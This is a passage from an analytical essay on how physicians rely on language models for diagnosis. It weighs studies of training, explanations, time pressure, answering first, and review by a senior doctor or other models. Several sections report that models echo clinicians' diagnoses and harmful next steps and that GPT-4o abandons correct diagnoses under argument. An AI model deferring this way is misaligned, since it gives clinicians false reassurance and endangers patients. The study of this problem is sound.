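Junior physicians also have the most to gain from a model. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians at four levels of seniority diagnosed five real cases each, first alone and then with a list of ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1. The two groups without specialist training in blood diseases improved significantly, but the hematologists did not. With the list, the four groups no longer differed significantly. Letting only a hospital's senior specialists use the model would reduce the risk from wrong advice but exclude the physicians it helps most.

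### Training

The Lahore trial with planted errors could not show whether its AI course helped, because everyone took it. An earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which ran between December 2024 and May 2025, may not answer the question either.

Sixty licensed physicians in Pakistan received training in AI, including the capabilities and limits of language models. Researchers then randomly assigned them to work with conventional resources alone or with a language model as well. They had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes, and 58 finished. Those with the model scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

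Physicians in both groups had taken the same AI training, so the trial shows that a model helps trained physicians. It does not show whether the model would have helped untrained physicians just as much, although the paper concludes that this result highlights the need for AI education.

A comparison with the American trial by Goh and colleagues gives some indirect support for training. Physicians in that trial had no such course, and access to GPT-4 barely raised their scores, although the model alone did much better. In Pakistan, physicians who used the model closed about 70% of the gap between unaided physicians and the model alone, which still scored 11.5 points above them. Training may have contributed to this, but the Pakistani physicians also started from 43% rather than 74%, so they had more to gain and more reason to defer to the model.

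Closing the gap suggests that physicians adopted the model's answers, but it is little evidence of whether they would resist its errors, since a physician who copied every answer from the model would have closed the gap completely.

The later trial had no group working without a model, but results from the earlier trial suggest that even flawed advice may have been better than none. Physicians without a model scored 42.6% in the earlier trial, while physicians in the later trial scored 73.3% even though half their cases came with wrong advice. The two trials are not directly comparable. Physicians with unmodified advice scored 84.9% in the later trial and 71.4% in the earlier one, so the later cases, graders or participants may have been more favorable. Subtracting that difference of 13.5 points still leaves the group with flawed advice at 59.8%, well above 42.6%.

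A course's content probably matters more than its length. Physicians can learn that models invent test results and make a habit of looking up every test a model mentions. That habit would have exposed the missing electromyogram in the ALS case. But a course on AI would not teach them that ALS usually spares the muscles around the eyes. Rodman and Zwaan's point about gaps in knowledge applies here, since a physician may be fully aware of automation bias and still lack the medical knowledge needed to reject the model's answer.

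### Explanations

When a model explains its answer, physicians can check its reasons, but those reasons may also make a wrong answer more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans, typing in a diagnosis rather than choosing from options. The radiologists were randomly assigned to four groups. One group worked without a model, and the other three each saw GPT-4's answers in a different format, including any errors GPT-4 had made.

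One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a painful eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket, and masses in her liver. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. Spitzer and colleagues show what GPT-4 wrote about her in each format:

- The plain answer was metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma of the eye, with a brief summary of the scans.
- The ranked list offered five diagnoses, with a reason for or against each. Metastatic carcinoma came first, and melanoma was not on the list.
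- The step-by-step explanation went through the long blindness, the scans and the surgery, and concluded that she had metastatic melanoma of the eye.

The step-by-step format produced the best results:

| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no model (95% CI) | Radiologists gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0–30.6% |
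| Ranked list | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. For the list, the column counts only the first diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The comparison with the list supports this, but radiologists were not noticeably better at rejecting wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning than with the plain answer. The percentages and group sizes imply that they repeated a wrong plain answer in about 34 of 120 cases (28%) and a wrong step-by-step answer in about 28 of 92 (30%).

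Most of the advantage of step-by-step explanations came from cases where the model was right. With these explanations, the model was right in 80% of cases and radiologists agreed with it in at least 90.8% of those, so they agreed with a correct diagnosis in at least 72.6% of all answers. With plain answers, the model was right in 75% of cases and radiologists agreed in at most 90.1% of those, or at most 67.6% of all answers. At least 5.0 points of the 7.2-point advantage over plain answers therefore did not come from catching errors. GPT-4 got one more diagnosis right in the set of 20 when asked to reason step by step, and the radiologists may also have followed its correct diagnoses more often.

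The researchers tried to adjust for the formats' differences in accuracy. Step-by-step explanations still had an advantage in a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. They had no significant advantage when the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. But radiologists with the language model's help got 90 to 96% of those cases right, so the language model must have been right in nearly all of them. That comparison therefore can't show much about catching errors either.

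Radiologists who saw a ranked list usually gave its first diagnosis even when it was wrong. This result is more surprising, since a list should remind physicians of the alternatives. The right diagnosis was second on the list in three of the seven cases where the first was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages people from thinking of others. However, the model made errors on different cases in each format, so the wrong answers on the lists may have been harder to recognize.

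In the *Rare Hematologic Diseases* study, reading ChatGPT-o1's reasoning did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses. Unlike in the radiology study, physicians saw the reasoning only after they had made a diagnosis and revised it in light of the model's list. Their third answer was not significantly better than their second. The reasoning also did not help when the list had left out the right diagnosis, but the study counted an unchanged answer as a failure, and such a list could hardly have improved anyone's answer.

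Experiments outside medicine help explain the mixed results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved accuracy by making people follow the advice more, but did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice. Some participants also saw whether the AI's assessment of the photographs agreed with its assessment of the car's specifications. They trusted the advice more when the two agreed, even though the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right.

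The same could happen with a patient. A model may report that the history, blood tests and scan all point to ALS, and the physician may take this as three separate pieces of evidence when the model interpreted all three based on the same mistaken guess.

So the studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. If explanations make people follow a usually correct model more often, average accuracy rises even though nobody catches more errors. In the dermatology study, citations that seemed to support CORA were associated with more acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Jabbour and colleagues found that image explanations did not protect clinicians from biased predictions. Unlike a color-coded warning, an explanation does not show the physician how likely the answer is to be wrong.

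An explanation may help more if the physician can check it quickly. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reliance on advice depends more on whether they can verify a claim themselves than on whether they get an explanation. For the patient in Lahore, software could have linked each finding to its place in the record, and a physician looking for the electromyogram would have found no link. Links would not help with a plausible argument built on real findings, because the physician would still have to judge whether the conclusion follows.

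### Time

AHRQ lists time pressure among the main causes of over-reliance, which suggests that giving physicians more time might help. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with predictions from an image-reading AI. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

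| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without the AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Right judgments replaced by the AI's wrong ones | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

A judgment counted as right if it put the sample on the correct side of 25% tumor cells, the minimum for a type of DNA sequencing. A pathologist who overestimates the share of tumor cells in a sample below this minimum may send it for sequencing that misses a mutation.

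Removing the countdown did not reduce how often experts abandoned correct judgments, though the resulting errors were smaller. The study had only 19 such cases in each condition, so it could easily have missed a difference in frequency. It could also have missed the effects of pressures that a countdown does not imitate, such as a backlog of samples.

The AI improved the experts' average estimates, but not their decisions about testing around the 25% limit. Experts switched to the AI's side of the limit 67 times, which corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. A laboratory that tracked only the average error would have missed this and concluded that the AI was helping.

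Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7% because they divide the 38 harmful switches by all 560 estimates, rather than only those where the expert had been right and the AI wrong. Calculated the same way, the rate in the dermatology study would be 2.3%, even though physicians there switched to more than a third of the wrong answers that contradicted their own right ones.

Some of the 38 switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimates of tumor cells vary a lot, and an expert who judged an image at 23% might well say 27% two weeks later. No group repeated the task without the AI, so the study can't show how many switches would have happened anyway. The reliance score has the same weakness. It compares how far the second estimate moved from the first with how far it remained from the AI's, so an expert who ignored the AI and estimated afresh would usually score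 above zero.

More experienced experts relied less on the AI. The predicted reliance score was about 0.18 lower at the highest of four experience levels than at the lowest. Relying less would protect experts from bad predictions but could also lead them to disregard good ones, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a physician's confidence in an assisted answer may partly reflect the model's influence.

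More time alone is unlikely to be enough for physicians to notice errors. Those in the Lahore trial had about twelve minutes per case, longer than many real consultations, and wrong advice still lowered their scores considerably. Extra time helps only if physicians spend it checking the answer and know enough to recognize a mistake.

### Testing whether a protection raises the resistance rate

Step-by-step explanations raised average accuracy in one experiment, and access to a model raised it among trained physicians. Experience is the only one of the four protections for which there is evidence of increased resistance to errors, and the clearest evidence comes from nine people reading brain scans. Nobody has yet shown that training, explanations or extra time increases the resistance rate of physicians using a language model.

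Settling this would take an experiment that, like the dermatology study, records physicians' answers before and after they see the model's. Researchers would randomly assign the protection and keep everything else the same:

- For training, half the physicians would take the course before the test and the other half afterward.
- For explanations, every physician would see the same diagnosis, right or wrong, and only some would see the reasoning. Asking the model for a different format, as Spitzer and colleagues did, changes the diagnosis too.
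- For time, physicians would have either a normal or an extended appointment's worth of minutes per case, with a similar total workload.

Researchers can't assign physicians a level of experience, but they can compare junior and senior physicians on cases that both answered correctly before seeing the model's wrong answer. This would remove most of the advantage seniors have from knowing more, although seniors may still be more confident in the same correct answer.

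Such a trial would have to be larger than any described here. To detect a rise in resistance from 65% to 75%, each group would need about 330 decisions in which the physician was right and the model was wrong. If each physician saw 20 cases, four with wrong answers from the model, and would have answered two of those four correctly without the model, each group would need at least 165 physicians.

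The trial should also report the adoption rate, because a course could raise resistance simply by making physicians distrust everything the model writes.

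## Does answering before asking the model keep the two opinions independent?

Physicians are often advised to settle on a diagnosis before consulting a language model, as Brode recommends in JAMA Internal Medicine. Physicians who do this cannot anchor on the model's answer when forming their own, and if they have written down a different diagnosis, they have to face the disagreement.

In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainees in general practice in Germany, participants typically described forming their own ideas before using a language model to confirm or challenge them. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one said. People are poor judges of what has persuaded them, so the interviews are better evidence of what trainees intend than of whether their judgment stays independent.

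The advice also protects only the physician's opinion. A physician who decides on myasthenia gravis and then types "I think this is myasthenia gravis, do you agree?" has given the model a diagnosis to repeat. The order of work therefore affects the two opinions separately:

| Arrangement | Can the model's answer sway the physician's first opinion? | Can the physician's opinion sway the model's answer? |
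|---|---|---|
| The model answers first and the physician reads its answer | Yes | No |
| The physician answers first and includes that answer in the message | No | Yes |
| Both answer from the case alone and then compare | No | No |

### Physicians who answer first tend to keep their answers

When an AI reads only images, answering first is enough to keep the physician's opinion and the AI's fully independent, because the AI never receives the physician's opinion. Experiments with such systems therefore test the advice to answer first under the most favorable conditions.

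In an early study, *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI's conclusions together with the X-ray. The others recorded provisional answers, then saw the AI's conclusions and could revise. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely changed an answer after learning that the AI disagreed. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion on those disagreements.

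Answering first can thus anchor physicians to their own answer instead of the AI's. It seems to raise the resistance rate and lower the adoption rate, so whether it helps depends on how accurate the AI is. In this study the AI was more accurate than the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its answer from the start benefited slightly from following it more, but following its errors offset most of the gain.

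Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared answering before seeing an AI's diagnosis with seeing the diagnosis first. They had 153 primary care physicians each diagnose 12 skin conditions from photographs. An image model supplied the AI diagnoses, and some physicians also saw an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process pictures. Physicians' final accuracy was about the same in either order, but more of them were "deferential" when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. This increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, among those who saw the written explanations.

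Xu and colleagues call this "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to an answer before asking the model. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department at Columbia (DBMI), concludes that physicians' ability to catch AI errors "depends on thinking for themselves first".

The evidence is weaker than that, because physicians counted as deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right, and each saw just two or three cases where it was wrong. Without help, physicians put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI would still have had about a three-in-four chance of missing every case the AI missed, and so of looking deferential. This affects both orders, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. But there were only about 19 physicians for each combination of order and explanation,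 so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four people.

### Both orders with GPT-4

Everett and colleagues compared answering before and after seeing the model's analysis, using a custom GPT-4 system that sets the physician's and the model's diagnoses side by side. Twenty-seven physicians saw the model's analysis of each vignette before answering. The other 43 first answered using conventional references such as UpToDate or Google, then pasted the vignette and their answers into the system, read its response, and kept or revised their answers. Each physician had an hour for up to six vignettes, and 39 of the 70 were still in training.

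| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physician first, then the model | 82% |
| Model first, then the physician | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The two orders differed by 3.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 10 points, but it could not rule out a smaller one. The 75% comes from the first answers of the same 43 physicians who then saw the model's response, so their improvement to 82% includes any gain they would have made from a second look without the model.

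Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps (confidence interval 1.1 to 16), which goes against the usual advice. These are the parts of the score that would most directly affect a patient. There was no such difference in how well physicians listed the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

One explanation is that the model was better than the physicians, so the physicians it influenced most did best. The trial had no planted errors, so deferring more would have done little harm. Another explanation is that one group got worse advice. The model read only that group's answers before giving its own, and doing so may have made its advice worse. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. If physicians benefited from being influenced, answering first reduces that benefit. If the model's advice got worse, physicians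 could still answer first but leave their answers out of the message.

The 8.9-point difference may also be partly due to chance. Everett and colleagues used a test that treats every case as separate evidence, even when one physician answered several, so the true margin of error is probably wider. They also randomized whole sessions of up to five physicians rather than individuals. Besides order, the groups differed in how they got the side-by-side comparison. It was optional for physicians who saw the model's answer first and automatic for the others, although the system failed to show it in 10% of the cases where it should have.

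In the group that answered first, the score for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after physicians saw the model's response and fell in 12. Eleven of the 12 declines were one point out of four, and the other was two points. These results suggest that physicians who answer first do not always stick to their answers the way the veterinary radiologists did. Fourteen of the 43 physicians sent the model only the required message, yet all 14 changed something after reading its reply.

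Nobody can produce the same count for the group that saw the model's analysis first, because those physicians never recorded an answer without it. Answering first is therefore useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy, because a hospital needs a record of its physicians' first answers to tell how often a model corrects them and how often it misleads them.

### An AI that gets steadily worse

GPT-4 was usually right on those vignettes, so the trial provides little evidence about whether answering first protects physicians from a failing model. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, though with one-word suggestions rather than a language model. Their 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, included 18 final-year medical students.

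Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with suggestions from what they believed was a 96% accurate AI. The researchers had edited the suggestions so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the fourth. Half the participants saw the suggestion before they heard each recording. The other half classified each recording first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.

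Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and answering first made no overall difference. In the last block, where every suggestion was wrong, participants who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. This is the opposite of what the advice predicts, but it may be due to chance, because the reported standard deviations imply a confidence interval for the gap of roughly −2 to 27 points. The researchers had also paired each sound in that block with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was broken, and participants may have reacted to that in different ways.

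Still, if answering first works as a protection, it should have shown some benefit when half or more of the suggestions were wrong. Before seeing the suggestions, participants who answered first were as accurate in the last block as in the first. So they had an independent opinion that was often right, but they gave it up. Their confidence in their initial answers fell from block to block, even though the accuracy of those answers didn't. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves rather than the AI.

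That was reasonable given what they had been told. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. When the two disagree about a heart sound, one of them must be right, and the chance that it is the AI is (0.2 × 0.96) / (0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.04), or about 86%, so the person should switch. The participants needed to learn that the AI was no longer right 96% of the time, but few did. Only six of the 48 mentioned declining reliability unprompted, three in each group. Answering first gives physicians their own opinion, but they also need a reason to keep it when the AI disagrees, such as evidence that the AI has become less reliable.

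### When the model repeats the physician

A language model introduces the opposite problem by echoing the physician's answers. Everett and colleagues noticed this in their transcripts, then measured it in a sample of 58 exchanges, half from each group and all from two of the six vignettes. They counted how often the model's "independent" analysis contained everything on a physician's list. When the model had not seen any physician's answers, they compared its analysis with the list of a physician in the other group who had worked on the same vignette.

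| | Model had seen the physician's answers | Model had not |
|---|---|---|
| All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared | 48% | 3% |
| All of the physician's next steps appeared | 52% | 24% |

GPT-4 was instructed to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's, but this evidently did not work reliably. The sample is small, and the researchers chose this analysis only after seeing the transcripts. Still, the difference between 48% (about 14 of 29 exchanges) and 3% (one of 29) is too large to attribute to chance.

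The model listed five diagnoses, so it could repeat all three of the physician's and still add two. Overlap does harm only when the physician's ideas keep a better one off the model's list. Lopez and colleagues tested for this by giving GPT-4o the answers physicians had written in the earlier trial. In 25 of those sets of answers, the physician had missed both the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it.

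Given only the vignettes, GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis in 482 of 500 runs (96%). When it also received the physicians' answers, it did so in 306 of 500 (61%). Most of the drop came from one vignette, on which the correct diagnosis fell from 90% of runs to 2%. Results did not change on three of the five vignettes. Echoing a physician's answer can therefore make no difference on most cases but do serious harm on one, and here it affected physicians who had missed the diagnosis and most needed a second opinion.

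Lopez and colleagues used 61 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine in their main experiment. They ran each of 21 model configurations 20 times per case under each condition. The expert input was a list of diagnoses that included the correct one, plus sensible next steps. The misleading input was the same list without the correct diagnosis, plus next steps that an inexperienced clinician might propose.

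Expert input raised the share of runs that listed the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and misleading input lowered it by an average of 5.4. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. The gain is less useful than these averages suggest, because a physician whose list already contains the correct diagnosis does not need the model to list it too. The loss affects physicians whose lists don't contain it. Expert input also made every configuration more likely to rank the correct diagnosis first, which could help a physician choose between several possibilities, though some of that increase may also come from the model repeating the physician's input.

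Models also repeated bad advice about what to do next. Clinicians had rated each of 246 harmful steps by the worst harm it could plausibly cause. The table gives averages over the 21 configurations:

| Potential harm | Steps repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Steps repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
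| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The models repeated the most dangerous steps less often, but still far too often for physicians to rely on them to catch such errors. The first column overstates the risk to a physician who asks once, because it counts any step that appeared in at least one of 20 runs. It also includes steps that a model would have suggested without seeing the clinician's. At its highest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Pro listed 39% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, although seeing the clinician's steps barely increased its overlap with them. GPT-4o's overlap rose by 34 percentage points, and it repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once. There were only about 27 potentially fatal steps, so the percentages in that row are rough.

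### Ways to reduce echoing

Software can run the same question through the model 20 times and keep only the steps that appear in more than half of the answers. This would lower the rate of harmful repetition from the value in the table's first column to the value in the second. It would also discard some good advice, since on average only 73% of the helpful steps supplied by experts passed this filter.

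An easier remedy is to change the wording of the prompt. Lopez and colleagues tried three versions on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The first described the user as an inexperienced clinician prone to mistakes, the second prefaced the clinician's reasoning with a statement that the clinician was not confident in it, and the third combined the two. On average, the models repeated 1.2% of moderately harmful steps in most runs, down from 24.2%, and 0.5% of severely harmful steps, down from 7.7%. They still benefited from expert input.

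The wording was less effective at preventing occasional repetition of the worst advice. The share of severely harmful steps that appeared at least once fell only from 31.1% to 23.5%. With GPT-5, one version raised the share of potentially fatal steps from 41% to 52%, although that is a difference of about three steps.

A physician can add "I am not confident in this" to any message, but one who is confident and wrong has no reason to, so it would be safer for the software to add it every time. Leaving the opinion out of the first message is even simpler. For models that are easily swayed, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's own list of diagnoses before entering any human reasoning. Physicians can do this and still follow the advice to commit first by writing their diagnosis in the chart, or on paper, and giving the model only the case.

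Arguing with the model after it answers calls for the same care. In runs where a model had chosen the correct diagnosis, the researchers argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o switched to the wrong diagnosis 97% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning turned on switched in only 6 to 7% of runs, but it was also hard to correct. When it started out wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, it switched in only about 27% of runs. Physicians learn almost nothing about who was right from persuading GPT-4o, and little more from failing to persuade GPT-5, so either model's answer is most informative before the argument starts.

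Newer models have replaced all of those tested. Results varied so much between models of similar age that a hospital would have to test the one it uses.

### What agreement is worth

Physicians who ask for a second opinion often want reassurance. Bihorac warns that agreement can be "reassuring but also deceiving". A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how misleading it can be.

Suppose that a physician's diagnosis is right 70% of the time. An independent model gives the same diagnosis in 80% of the cases where the physician is right and in 10% of those where the physician is wrong. By Bayes' rule, when the two agree, the chance that the physician is right is

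(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.56 / 0.59 ≈ 95%

An echoing model has seen the physician's diagnosis. It repeats that diagnosis in 95% of the cases where it is right and in 60% of those where it is wrong. Agreement then means much less:

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.665 / 0.845 ≈ 79%

Here is what would happen with 1,000 patients:

| | Independent model | Echoing model |
|---|---|---|
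| Agrees, physician right | 560 | 665 |
| Agrees, physician wrong | 30 | 180 |
| Disagrees, physician right | 140 | 35 |
| Disagrees, physician wrong | 270 | 120 |

The echoing model would seem more helpful in daily use, because it agrees with the physician in 845 cases, compared with 590 for the independent model. But when it agrees, the physician's chance of being right rises only from 70% to 79%. A physician who mistakes its agreement for an independent opinion will feel 95% sure and be wrong about one time in five. The echoing model also disagrees with only 120 of the physician's 300 mistakes, compared with 270 for the independent model.

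The echoing model's one advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. When it disagrees, the physician is wrong 77% of the time, compared with 66% for the independent model. A physician whose model usually agrees should therefore take its rare disagreements seriously.

The 95% is plausible. Chanda and colleagues' study of CORA, the system that answers from dermatology guidelines, allows a rough check, because CORA answered without seeing the physicians' choices. The physicians' first answers and CORA's were both right in 473 decisions and both wrong in 44. Even if they had picked the same wrong option all 44 times, the physicians would have been right in 91% of the decisions where the two agreed. Agreement might be a less reliable sign of a right answer in a clinic, where nobody screens the questions beforehand.

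### Mistakes that coincide without any exposure

A physician who answers before asking the model may still make the same mistakes as the model, because language models learn from text that people wrote and can pick up people's habits of reasoning. Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier tested GPT-4 for human biases in a 2025 NEJM AI study, described in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025). They wrote ten pairs of short cases. Both versions in a pair contained the same facts, but one was worded to trigger a well-known human bias. GPT-4 answered each version in the role of 500 different clinicians.

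The model showed a bias in nine of the ten pairs of case versions. It recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of its answers when the case gave the survival rate, but in only 12% when the case gave the same figures as a death rate. That 63-point gap compares with 34 points among physicians in earlier studies. The order of the facts also mattered. Every answer listed pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, as a possible diagnosis when the case opened with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% did when it opened with the patient's history of chronic lung disease.

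Physicians and models often read the same referral letter. If the letter about the patient in Lahore had opened with trouble swallowing and growing weakness, and mentioned her eyelids only near the end, both might have started from ALS even though neither had seen the other's answer. If the independent model in the illustrative example gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30% of the physician's mistakes instead of 10%, agreement would raise the physician's chance of being right to 86% rather than 95%.

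It is unknown whether physicians and models often make the same mistakes. Wang and Redelmeier did not give the same cases to physicians or count shared mistakes, and asking a model to play a clinician may make it more likely to reproduce clinicians' faults. Gemini 1.0 Pro, the other model they tested, had different biases from GPT-4, sometimes in the opposite direction from people's, which would make shared mistakes less likely. GPT-4 also almost entirely avoided the common human error of ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a screening test. It calculated the probability of disease correctly about 94% of the time, whether the disease was common or rare. A second opinion is most useful on questions like this, which physicians tend to get wrong and the model usually gets right.

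Both models are long out of date, and their successors may have different biases, but much the same remedy would apply. Software could give the model the findings in a different order from the one the physician read, or in several orders, and show whether the answer changes.

### A trial of the order of work

No trial has compared a fully separated pair of opinions with the two arrangements that Everett and colleagues tested. One that did would randomly assign individual physicians to four groups:

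1. The physician reads the model's answer before giving one.
2. The physician answers, and the model receives that answer along with the case.
3. The physician answers, the model receives only the case, and the physician then sees both answers and makes a final decision.
4. The physician answers and then reconsiders with conventional references and no model.

Comparing groups 2 and 3 would show how much damage echoing does. Comparing groups 1 and 3 would show whether committing first helps or hurts when the model's advice is equally good in both. Group 4 would show how much physicians improve just by looking again. All the groups with a model should see its answers in the same layout.

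The researchers would run the model on every case many times beforehand to find the cases it tends to get wrong. They could then compare the groups' final accuracy on those cases separately from the rest. Adoption and resistance rates could not be used for this comparison, because physicians in group 1 never give an unaided answer. The study would need nearly 400 final answers per group on cases the model gets wrong to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 50% to 60% on those cases. Everett and colleagues had 254 answers in total, mostly on cases the model got right.

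Physicians should also state how sure they are at the end, because echoing might leave them much too confident even if it barely changes how often they are right. Overconfidence matters because a confident physician orders fewer tests.

Some of the benefit of answering first may appear only later, when physicians work without the model. Bihorac describes a preprint from China in which fourth-year medical students practiced with different kinds of AI. A week after losing access, 24.6% of those who had started with an AI that only asked about their reasoning solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers from the start and 9% of those who had practiced without AI. This was one case, and the analysis left out about a fifth of the randomized students. If the result holds up, having to think first helps learners, but mainly when something prompts them to examine their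 reasoning. A trial with practicing physicians could retest them without the model after some months.

How the case reaches the model is the hardest thing to reproduce in a trial. In the trials so far, physicians pasted in a vignette that someone else had written. In a clinic, physicians often write the description themselves, after they have begun to suspect a diagnosis. A physician who suspects ALS may describe the weakness in detail and leave out the eyelids. This choice of facts conveys the physician's opinion to the model, even if the message never mentions a diagnosis. To test this, half of the physicians in group 3 could write their own summary of a long patient record, while the software sent the full record to the model for the other half. If the model's answers were more accurate with the full record, keeping the diagnosis out of the message would not be enough to make the model's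 opinion independent.

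## What supervision by a senior doctor or a second model adds

Physicians who answer before seeing the model's answer may still drop their own when the model disagrees. If that switch is a mistake, a supervisor could catch it then, but researchers have barely tested whether one would.

Seven of the main experiments on physicians and language models, by Qazi, Goh, Everett, Chanda, Spitzer, Wu and their colleagues, had 472 participants in total, and the physicians' answers went straight to scoring. In an eighth, a follow-up to the Lahore trial, three language models rated the advice that physicians saw. No senior doctor reviewed a decision in any of the eight. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a similar trial, in which physicians each diagnosed five cases on a web platform, first alone and then with assistance. A senior physician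 took part only to settle disagreements between the graders.

These experiments show how physicians decide when nobody reviews the decision, but not whether the lack of review caused the errors, because no supervised group received the same wrong advice. A senior doctor might have stopped most of the errors in Lahore, or might have read the same confidently worded paragraph about ALS and agreed with it.

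*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a study by Xin and colleagues that followed 372 senior medical students through 12 months of hospital rotations. The students used image-reading AI and decision support software under the supervision of senior clinicians. The study provides little evidence about what the supervisors added, because it had no unsupervised group for comparison and relied on the students' own reports of their critical thinking.

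### Three models rate the advice

Qazi and colleagues posted the follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, as a preprint on June 2, 2026. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw two warnings:

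- A message gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes.
- A rating of the recommendation for that case appeared as a number and a traffic-light color. It was the average confidence of three language models from different families.

Physicians who received warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence so far that an outside check helps physicians cope with a language model's errors, although the true gain could be anywhere from barely noticeable to very large.

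According to the trial's registration, the software chose the color based on how confident Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were in ChatGPT's advice. GPT-5.1 is from the same family of models as ChatGPT. The light was red if the three models' average confidence was lower than ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the test questions, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three were 100% confident.

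Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 65% average about 88%, so one low rating turns the light red. Ratings of 99%, 99% and 98% produce an orange light, even though all three are close to 100%. Green lights were therefore probably rare, and physicians had to learn that orange often meant the advice was fine.

The three models rated ChatGPT's recommendation, not the physician's answer. Their ratings could flag a wrong diagnosis before a physician accepted it, but not a physician's decision to reject a right one. This makes them a narrower check than a senior doctor who hears the physician's plan.

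Everyone in the group with warnings got both, so the trial can't show which one helped. Displaying an accuracy figure costs a hospital nothing, but producing a rating means running several models on every answer. The accuracy message is the same for every case, so it can only make physicians more or less wary of all the advice, whereas a rating can make them warier of the bad advice in particular. Separating the effects would take four groups: no warning, the message, the rating, and both.

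The 7.6 points are also an average over all six cases. If the warnings made no difference on the three cases with sound advice, they raised scores by about 15 points on the three with planted errors. If they instead led physicians to reject some of the sound advice, the gain on the cases with errors was larger.

### Why the gain does not cancel half the earlier loss

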